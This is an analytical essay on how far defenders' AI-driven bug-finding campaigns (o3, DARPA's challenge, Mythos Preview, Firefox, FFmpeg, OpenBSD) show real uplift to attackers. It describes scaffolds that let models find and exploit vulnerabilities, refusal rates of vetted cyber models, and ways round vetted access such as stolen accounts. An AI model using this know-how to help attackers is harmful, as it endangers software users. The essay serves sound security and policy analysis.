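# What AI bug-hunting by defenders shows about help to attackers

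## What is attacker uplift, and why is it not the same as AI capability?

Attacker uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI system and what the same attacker would achieve with the best other tools available. The term matters in computer security because AI systems now find many flaws in widely used software, and most of the published finds come from defenders: AI laboratories, software vendors, security firms and maintainers of free software. These finds are good evidence of what the systems can do for the defenders who published them, but much weaker evidence of how much the systems would help an amateur with few resources, or an intelligence service that could already break into networks without them.

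### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose small firms use an invented program, Ledgerly, to keep their invoices on a web server. Ledgerly checks who is asking before it opens an invoice, but its programmers forgot the check for one rarely used file type, so an outsider can read any firm's invoices. The missing check is a vulnerability, which Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET describes as a flaw in a program's design or implementation that someone can exploit to compromise its security or function.

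A researcher at a security firm uses a language model to look for such mistakes. She places the model in a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its output. Some of the tools are old, such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of odd input to see what breaks. CSET describes AI agents that set up and run a fuzzer, read the results and adjust the next run. By evening the scaffold has produced 40 findings, meaning suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has confirmed. Then comes triage, the work of checking which findings are real, new and serious. Thirty-seven are false alarms, two are real but trivial, and one is the missing check.

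To prove the flaw, she writes an exploit, code that uses the vulnerability to do something Ledgerly should forbid, and runs it against her own copy. The flaw is a zero-day because no patch exists. She reports it, the vendor issues a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. It is now an n-day, a publicly known flaw that still works against every firm that has not updated. Months later a criminal group uses it against a builders' merchant, and a tracking body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs. If the criminals had found the missing check independently, that would have been a rediscovery.

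For the criminals, the invoices are one link in an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. Their goal is money, which the invoices alone don't give them. The researcher's published report is a defensive result, because it describes AI finding a vulnerability for someone who meant to have it fixed.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it can take very different amounts of work. CSET points out that an exploit for a simple web flaw like Ledgerly's often needs only a few lines of code, and that models' training data includes many similar ones. Flaws in how a program handles memory are harder to exploit, because the exploit has to control the program's state while it runs and get past protections that don't appear in the source code. CSET found models much less reliable at exploiting these flaws. The newest models have made some of that assessment outdated, but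 turning a bug into a working attack still takes more work, which a count of bugs doesn't measure.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

For an attacker *a* and a task *t*, uplift is the gap between two probabilities:

U(a, t) = P(success | a, AI) − P(success | a, baseline)

The baseline is what the attacker would achieve without the AI system in question. Some writers prefer to divide the probability of success with AI by the probability without it, rather than subtract, and the choice can change the conclusion. A novice is a person without professional security training or experience. A skilled attacker is a state service or criminal group that already finds or exploits vulnerabilities without AI. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success at some task from 2% to 12%, and a skilled state team's from 80% to 90%. (These numbers are invented.) Both gain 10 percentage points, but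 the novice's ratio is 6 and the state team's is 1.125.

Ratios can make AI look very helpful to amateurs and almost useless to professionals, because a high starting success rate limits how far the ratio can rise. The state team started at 80%, so even a perfect tool could give it a ratio of only 1.25. Yet its chance of failure has halved, from 20% to 10%, while the novice still fails 88% of the time. Ratios can also exaggerate small gains when the starting success rate is near zero. An improvement from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 is a tenfold uplift but a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated.

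The difference also leaves out how many attackers there are and how much each success harms the victim. With the invented numbers, 1,000 novices who each try once would have 100 extra successes, and ten state teams would have one. A bank worried about fraud should care most about the novices' 100 successes, while a grid operator may care more about the state teams' single success.

Uplift also depends on how the task is specified. Suppose a state team would take six months to get into a network without AI and three weeks with it. The team gains nothing on the task "get in eventually" but a great deal on "get in within a month". AI might also let the team attack ten times as many targets on the same budget, with the same chance of success against each. So *t* has to include a target, a deadline and a budget, or the formula will leave out speed and scale, which may be most of what AI offers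 skilled attackers.

Uplift can be negative, too. A novice who cannot do triage may spend a week on the 37 false alarms.

Nobody observes both probabilities for the same attack, because the attacker either had the AI system or did not. Trials with human participants, including RAND's, avoid this problem by comparing groups, but records of real attacks mostly don't allow that comparison.

### Capability, access and uplift

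Public debate tends to treat three different things as one: what the best AI system can do, who can use it, and what it adds for a given user. OpenAI's recent cyber models show how much they can differ.

Capability here means what an AI system can do under the best conditions its testers can arrange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rates the company's model Astra "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's cyber scale. OpenAI says this means the model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. This claim describes the model's abilities and doesn't mention an attacker.

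Access depends on release decisions, prices, vetting and theft. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, dated 21 October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it sells the tools it wants defenders to adopt, but its argument for helping defenders first only makes sense if a capability can exist before most people have access to it.

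Uplift depends on capability, access and a user, and each can change without the others. A laboratory that trains a stronger model but gives outsiders no access to it has raised capability without giving them any uplift. Publishing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, can sharply increase uplift for people with no other access, even if the model is no more capable than the best existing ones.

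Even with access, test scores are an imperfect guide to real-world performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that AI systems kept improving on standard tests but succeeded less often at realistic workplace tasks. Models have improved considerably since October 2025, and the finding concerned general work rather than hacking. But one of their explanations still applies: tests favour problems with clear answers and established methods, which a live target doesn't offer.

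### Choosing the baseline

The second term of the formula looks innocent, but it can change the answer severalfold. Let the invented novice succeed 12% of the time with this year's model, and vary only what the novice would have had instead:

| What the novice has otherwise | Success without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 2% | 10 points | 6 |
| Search and existing hacking tools | 6% | 6 points | 2 |
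| Search, tools and last year's models | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |

All three rows describe the same person using the same model. An internet-only baseline overstates the uplift from any particular model because it counts help that free, well-documented hacking tools already give as uplift from AI. This baseline makes even less sense for a state service, which already has trained staff and exploits it has bought or built.

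Comparing a new model with last year's models is the strictest comparison, and the right one for a laboratory deciding whether to release the new model, especially if last year's include open-weight models that nobody can recall. But if five yearly releases each add two points over the one before, they add ten points in total without any single release looking alarming. Measuring AI's overall effect on hacking requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

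"Best tools otherwise available" in the definition of uplift therefore includes older AI models when the question is about one new system, but not when it is about AI in general. A claim about uplift is hard to check without a stated baseline, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

### How developers define cyber uplift

People often call a worrying amount of uplift "material uplift". The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities trigger which precautions. These frameworks mostly describe the amount with adjectives instead of defining it.

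OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by running whole operations by itself against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools but no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

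The same document's High threshold for biology defines uplift, though without a number. It specifies who gets the help (a "novice" with a basic technical background) and compared with what (unlimited access to the tools of 2021). The cyber threshold specifies neither an attacker nor a baseline. OpenAI does make a comparison when deciding which categories of risk to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the actor could not cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. But a category can pass that test once, and the cyber thresholds for individual models do not repeat it.

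There are reasonable arguments for this design. A laboratory can test what a model does before release, but uplift depends on who uses it afterwards. And if the fear is a flood of automated attacks, it may matter little who launches them. However, the design means that "High" and "Critical" do not measure how much anyone gains from the model.

OpenAI comes closer to defining uplift in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The middle of its three cyber tiers covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the same bottlenecks. This definition at least specifies a kind of attacker, but OpenAI does not say how much uplift is substantial, although it describes the tiers as an attempt to quantify capabilities. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it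 could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the rating a poor measurement, because a high rating can mean only that OpenAI could not rule out danger.

These texts keep changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it rated Astra under the existing thresholds. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Cyber offence also falls under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which Anthropic says it sorts model capabilities into tiers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, at version 3.1 since April 2026, lists its cyber levels under misuse. A commentary on that update, *Google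 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The broadest version of that complaint comes from SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover all kinds of risk, involve judgement, and predate the 2026 revisions, but the criticism of undefined terms still applies to "substantial capability uplift".

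Adding a number would not be enough to measure uplift, however. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a model crosses the cyber threshold when it solves, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider could check that, but it measures capability, and METR notes that developers may want other tiers that focus on uplift instead of full automation. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises companies to spell out the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and the differing abilities of attackers, from novices to advanced groups. A number attached to that description would measure uplift.

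### From bugs found to attackers helped

The inference in question goes from "a defender found N bugs with AI" to "attacker *a* gains U". GPT-6 Cyber is an example with a large N. According to NDTV, OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Of those 948 vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known.

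N is a count produced by one well-equipped team, while U is the difference between two probabilities for a particular attacker. Inferring U from N requires several premises. The attacker must have access to a comparable system and the skill to run it and sort its output. The flaws must still be open when the attacker arrives, which is less likely if the defender was looking for them in order to fix them. Finding flaws, rather than a later step in the attack, must have been what held the attacker back. The attacker must also not have had an equally good way in already. Risk models include a number for each of these factors, but most public arguments omit them all.

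Poor bug-finding does not imply low uplift either. A model that never finds a new bug could still give a novice a large U by helping them exploit n-days, publicly known bugs that thousands of firms have not patched.

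## What went into the published AI bug finds?

Every count of bugs comes from a campaign in which somebody chose the software, paid for the runs and sorted the output. Companies often say little about that work, but the people in charge of six campaigns since May 2025 published enough to show roughly what help the model had. The campaigns range from one researcher with a public model to a browser maker with more than a hundred people contributing code. In all six, the model could read the program's source code.

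### How the searches worked

The earliest campaign needed the least equipment and the most expertise. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Sean Heelan found a zero-day in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's network file-sharing server. He used OpenAI's o3, a model available to paying customers, without a scaffold. But he had already been auditing ksmbd and had found one bug there by hand, which he used as a test. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing everything needed to find the bug, told it what class of flaw to look for, and explained how ksmbd worked and who might attack it. He then ran the same query 100 times.

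o3 found the known bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, which he doesn't explain.) Next he gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. It found the known bug only once in 100 runs, but among the other reports was a similar bug that he hadn't known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

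A hit rate of 8% is less of a handicap than it looks, because anyone can run the query again. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in *n* runs is 1 − 0.92^*n*, which passes 95% at 36 runs. By then the searcher has, on average, three correct reports and ten false alarms, and has to work out which are which. At the 1% rate of the larger test, reaching 95% takes 299 runs. Repetition turns a search problem into a triage problem, and Heelan could do the triage because he knew the code. (He learned something from it too: the new report made him realise that his own fix for the old bug was inadequate.)

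Later campaigns handed much of the triage to software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, barred human help during the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems for finding and patching vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. DARPA planted 70 bugs in the code, so it knew which ones the systems had missed, something ordinary bug hunters never know. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 and patched 43. Elsewhere DARPA gives the rates as 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 planted bugs rather than 70. The systems also found 18 real bugs that DARPA had not planted. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, maintainers discovered and patched one of these in parallel.

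Publicly available models were enough for the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, while the other two winners combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. People helped before the final, while the teams were building their systems. By then, DARPA had cut the field from 42 teams to seven.

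Anthropic's researchers also use the running program to determine whether a bug is real. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold they consider simple. Mythos Preview, at the time Anthropic's strongest model for security work, gets the source code and a working copy of the program in an isolated environment and is asked, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, read the code and test suspected bugs by running the program. A final copy filters out trivial reports, and hired security professionals check the most serious ones before maintainers see them.

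The published finds rely heavily on AddressSanitizer, an existing tool that detects invalid uses of memory while a program runs. A model can easily report a memory bug that doesn't exist, but only a real one triggers the tool. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory bugs partly for this reason and partly because they have long experience exploiting them. A missing permission check like Ledgerly's doesn't crash anything, so it is harder to confirm automatically.

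Even a real crash may not be a vulnerability. Early in 2026 Anthropic tried an older, publicly available model, Opus 4.6, on the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, its researchers validated the first few crashes by hand, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each one. They sent 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say that all of them were true positives, but *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from the search, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), and most of them mattered little for security.

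Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing system. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes many copies of a model working in parallel, each searching one file for bugs and writing test cases to confirm them. Other software removes duplicates, tracks the bugs and helps ship the fixes. Mozilla's engineers say this software is specific to each project and took a lot of adjustment, but that swapping in a new model afterwards was trivial. With Mythos Preview, the system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

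The twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 reflects much more than a change of model. Anthropic's staff ran the earlier search, and Mozilla's engineers ran the later one with a better scaffold and far more knowledge of Firefox. Mozilla credits both stronger models and much better techniques for using them. It says Opus 4.6 also found an "impressive amount" in early trials of the new scaffold but gives no count, so the two causes' effects can't be separated.

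The count of 271 bugs is a poor guide to the number of usable attacks. Mozilla mostly doesn't build exploits. It rates a bug high-severity from the way the program fails, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Some of the published examples escape from the sandbox, the walled-off process in which Firefox displays a web page, but only after an attacker has taken over that process with a separate bug, which a real attacker would also have to find. Counting such bugs makes sense for a defender who wants to fix as much as possible. Mozilla's engineers also saw the model repeatedly try one escape route that an earlier design change had closed.

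The security firm depthfirst found 21 new bugs in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, without using Mythos Preview. FFmpeg had already undergone decades of fuzzing and recent AI searches by Google and Anthropic. depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* describes a specialised agent that maps where outside data enters a program, follows the data through the code and confirms each bug by running the program. The company doesn't name the models the agent uses.

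### What the prices include

depthfirst puts its total cost at roughly $1,000, or about $48 a bug, and contrasts this with the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on FFmpeg. The two searches found different bugs, though, and depthfirst doesn't say how many runs failed, how long its staff worked or what the agent cost to build. The $1,000 is best read as a bill for computing.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own numbers. The run that found their best-known bug, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50. But it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. They note that the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the bug.

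DARPA's headline cost was $152 per successful task, which could be a proof of a bug, a patch, an assessment of another tool's warning or a bundle of these. In the final, computing and model use cost $359,000, including $82,000 for the models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct bugs found, planted and real, although the money also paid for patches. The total excludes the teams' salaries and the $350,000 in model credits that each participating AI company contributed, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). After the final, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million in further prizes for work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

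Neither company gives the cost of the Firefox search. The $4,000 cited in coverage of the Opus 4.6 work (e.g. The Hacker News, 2026) is the cost of a separate experiment. Anthropic asked the model several hundred times to turn known Firefox bugs into exploits, and it succeeded twice.

| Campaign | Model and who could use it then | Scaffold | Source code | Published cost | Triage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
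| Heelan, Linux kernel | o3; paying customers | None | 3,300 to 12,000 lines he selected | None given | Heelan himself | 1 new bug |
| DARPA final | Commercial models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Seven autonomous systems; four released at once, the rest promised | 54 million lines | $359,000 for computing and models | DARPA, which knew the planted bugs; maintainers for real ones | 54 of 70 planted bugs, 18 real ones |
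| Anthropic, Firefox | Opus 4.6; public | Anthropic's agent scaffold | Nearly 6,000 files | None given for the search | Anthropic, then Mozilla | 112 reports, 22 vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, open-source scans | Mythos Preview; Anthropic and selected partners | One agent per file, crash detector, filtering agent | Full code and a running copy | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg; no total | Outside security firms, or maintainers directly | 23,019 unconfirmed findings by 22 May 2026 |
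| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | Mythos Preview; Anthropic and selected partners | Mozilla's own, built on its fuzzing system | Full code, parts of which the model could alter for tests | None given | Mozilla's engineers | 271 bugs |
| depthfirst, FFmpeg | Unnamed, but not Mythos Preview | The company's own agent | About 1.5 million lines | About $1,000 | The agent, by running the program | 21 bugs |

### From 23,019 findings to 126 CVEs

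The largest count of findings in the table is also the most disputed. It comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to get flaws fixed in open-source software and in the products of about 50 partners. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Two months later, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared that figure with what the public could see. His *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 1,611 entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger (7% of the findings) and 126 published CVEs (0.5%), and concluded that AI bug-finding had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

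Precision, the share of findings that were real, is the number confirmed divided by the number *checked*. The 0.5% doesn't measure precision, because in May nobody had checked most of the 23,019 findings, and a confirmed bug can go without a CVE for a long time, or for ever.

Most of the drop from 23,019 to 1,611 comes from findings still waiting to be checked. The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and before reporting a serious finding, Anthropic usually has an outside firm reproduce the bug, reassess its severity and write it up. This review also removes false findings. By 22 May, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and rejected 165 of them, or 9.4%.

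Duplicates can be removed at any stage. On 2 November Anthropic lowered some of its published totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). Sometimes other people had already found the bug. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Disclosure rules explain part of the fall from 1,611 entries to 126 CVEs. Anthropic's policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before details become public, or about 45 days from the release of a patch. A bug reported on 22 May would have reached its 90-day limit on 20 August, after Garrity's count. But Garrity noted that more than 150 findings had already passed their deadlines without Anthropic publishing them. Maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

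Many fixed bugs never get their own CVE. Mozilla's three CVEs for internally found bugs in Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs, including some found by other search methods. depthfirst lists nine CVEs for its 21 FFmpeg bugs (its text says eight), and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed the other 12 without one. Some projects publish only a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice on the site that hosts their code, and others release the fix without an advisory. CVEs are also hard to attribute to a particular campaign. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one named Glasswing.

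Later counts show that the ratio of CVEs to findings is a poor measure of accuracy. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 findings, including some from its other models, and 230 CVEs. The number of CVEs had nearly doubled since Garrity's count, but the ratio had risen only from 0.5% to 0.6% because the searches kept adding findings. If Anthropic had stopped scanning in May, the ratio would have been higher, but the findings would have been no more accurate.

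Anthropic's preferred figure also has problems. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. "Valid" here includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs outside the project's security concerns, which maintainers are unlikely to fix. Findings rated serious are also overrepresented in the firms' sample, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The valid share of all findings would be 16% if every unreviewed finding were false and 99% if every one were real. The firms' results make the bottom of that range hard to believe, but they don't show where in the range the true figure lies. The reporting figures don't settle it either, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings straight to maintainers without this outside check.

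The model's severity ratings have held up less well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But of the 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical by late May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later looked at findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These are different samples, but the maintainers' ratings deserve the most weight because maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

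Garrity also questioned Anthropic's validity rate, because the ledger then had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a withdrawal need not mean a false alarm. Anthropic withdraws an entry when a finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to the description produces a new entry. Garrity's complaint that the numbers don't reconcile is better supported, since Anthropic's dashboard at the time counted 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as its ledger.

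### What goes unpublished

In April, security writer Bruce Schneier called the Firefox count extraordinary (Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). By June, he found something "fishy" in the Glasswing data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of an unpatched bug would help attackers. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the objection. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the description. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the bug is real, and the ledger has no entries for runs that found nothing.

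Those missing runs matter because people mostly publish successes. Suppose 50 teams each spend $2,000 on a search, five find a serious bug, and only those five write about it. Readers see five accurate reports of a bug found for $2,000, but the 50 teams together spent $100,000, or $20,000 per bug.

Real campaigns have similar gaps. depthfirst wanted to learn whether its agent could rediscover the FFmpeg bugs that Google and Anthropic had found, as well as find new ones, but it reported only the new ones. Heelan published his misses and false alarms, though his post might have attracted far less attention if o3 had found nothing new. DARPA's final is least affected by this problem, because DARPA had announced the contest in advance and knew how many bugs it had planted. The 16 planted bugs that every system missed are among the few published failures in the field.

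Some successes also go unpublished. Anthropic says it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report, and attackers who find bugs with AI have reason to keep quiet. So the public record can undercount the bugs that AI searches find while making the searches look cheaper and more reliable than they are.

### What a published find proves

Even a single confirmed find shows that the bug existed and that the system, with the help it had, could find it, however many failed attempts went unreported. Mozilla's 271 fixes would still be real if the search had cost ten times what people assume. A defensive result is therefore solid evidence of capability, but only a lower bound on it, because a better scaffold or more runs might have found more.

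It doesn't show how often the system would succeed on another program, or which parts of the help it needed. To learn that, someone would have to remove one part at a time and keep the rest fixed, as some later replications with smaller models have tried to do. Of the six campaigns, Heelan's comes closest to such a test. When he gave o3 all the command handlers instead of only the relevant code, it found the known bug in 1 of 100 runs, down from 8. The counts are small, but they suggest that much of o3's success in the easier test came from an expert who already knew where to look.

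## Which of the defenders' advantages do attackers lack?

Since Heelan's experiment with o3, several companies have repeated bug searches without the strongest models, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University has measured how much a scaffold helps. Professionals ran all of these tests, so the results show what experts can do with less equipment but don't show what an amateur could do. None of the tests involved a state team, so judgements about states have to rest on what intelligence services ordinarily have, such as money and trained staff.

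### Restricted models and fewer refusals

In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned wider access, and said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its own vetted-access programme would grow to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

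OpenAI has offered two tiers of vetted access since August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review and finding vulnerabilities, and Daybreak Red also permits offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Users of both tiers must verify their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign a binding agreement.

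Vetting doesn't necessarily bring much more help with attack techniques. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test of high-risk requests, such as how to bypass a login. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Blue version about 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. OpenAI's later access table shows a similar pattern. Blue users get its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards, Red users get it with fewer refusals, and GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. Even the most trusted users meet some refusals. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in Project Glasswing, found that Mythos Preview resisted some legitimate requests, although the partners' version lacked the extra safeguards of public models.

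A novice would probably fail the vetting for the specialised models. A criminal group could try to buy a stolen account. Forescout, a security company that monitors criminal forums, found people advertising stolen subscriptions to commercial AI services. Vetted accounts should be harder to steal, because OpenAI requires hardware security keys, and harder to misuse for long, because it monitors them. A state could recruit someone at a vetted company, steal a model or train its own.

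### Can weaker models find the same bugs?

Losing access to Mythos Preview matters less if cheap models can find the same bugs. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took two of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. He cut out the function containing each bug and gave it to eight small or cheap models, six of them open-weight, in a single request without tools.

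All eight models recognised the FreeBSD bug, a standard mistake in which a program copies more data into a space than it can hold. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The OpenBSD bug was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained most of it, but Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Fort concluded that the defenders' advantage lies in the system around the model rather than in the model.

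Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hard part by picking out the function for the models to examine. Someone who doesn't know about the bug has to find that function among many thousands. AISLE's OpenBSD prompt also told the models which behaviour to think about. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

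Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) quantified the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing each bug, and then on the function alone. No model gave a fully correct account of either bug in any whole-file run. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight whole-file runs, but when shown only the function, it identified at least two of the bug's three elements in all eight runs.

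*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), exaggerates when it claims that the models mostly failed even on the isolated functions. The three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs on isolated code. The essay's point about exploits is better supported, because AISLE asked its models to describe an exploit but never to build one.

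AISLE replied with a public tool called nano-analyzer. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how it reads each file in a program separately. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, a second request looks for bugs, and several rounds of sceptical review discard weak findings. AISLE first gave it the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD bug. Six models found the bug in 13 of 18 runs. AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the tool's review, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory bug about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing.

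This answers only part of the objection, because the first test still started with the right file. Fort argues that a full scan would have given the same result, since the tool reads each file separately. That is true of detection but not of triage. In a full scan, the finding would have had to rank in the top 30 to 40 among hundreds of others, and AISLE didn't test whether it would. Fort also doesn't report finding the OpenBSD bug this way, and the tool reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered earlier.

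Vidoc Security, another vendor, did rediscover the OpenBSD bug with a public model. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 inside a free coding agent. The model first planned how to divide the file, and then separate copies examined each part. Opus 4.6 found the bug in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 found it in none. Vidoc and Semgrep scored their results differently, so Vidoc's result isn't exactly comparable with Opus 4.6's eight misses in Semgrep's test, but dividing up the file probably explains much of the difference.

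For some kinds of bug, the restricted model may give defenders no advantage. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* looked at missing permission checks like the one in Ledgerly, which are simple web flaws that need the least skill to exploit. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 setups by the share of known bugs it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since Mythos ran in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw and Semgrep scored it by a different method.

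### What a scaffold adds

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, measured a scaffold's contribution most directly, although their task was breaking into networks through known flaws rather than finding new ones. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, each with valuable data or machines as targets. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 networks with an expert's prompt but no elaborate scaffold, and in 37 with the Incalmo scaffold. Success meant reaching at least one target in at least one of five attempts, a generous standard, but in 28 networks Incalmo did so in all five. A successful attack cost at most $15 in model use.

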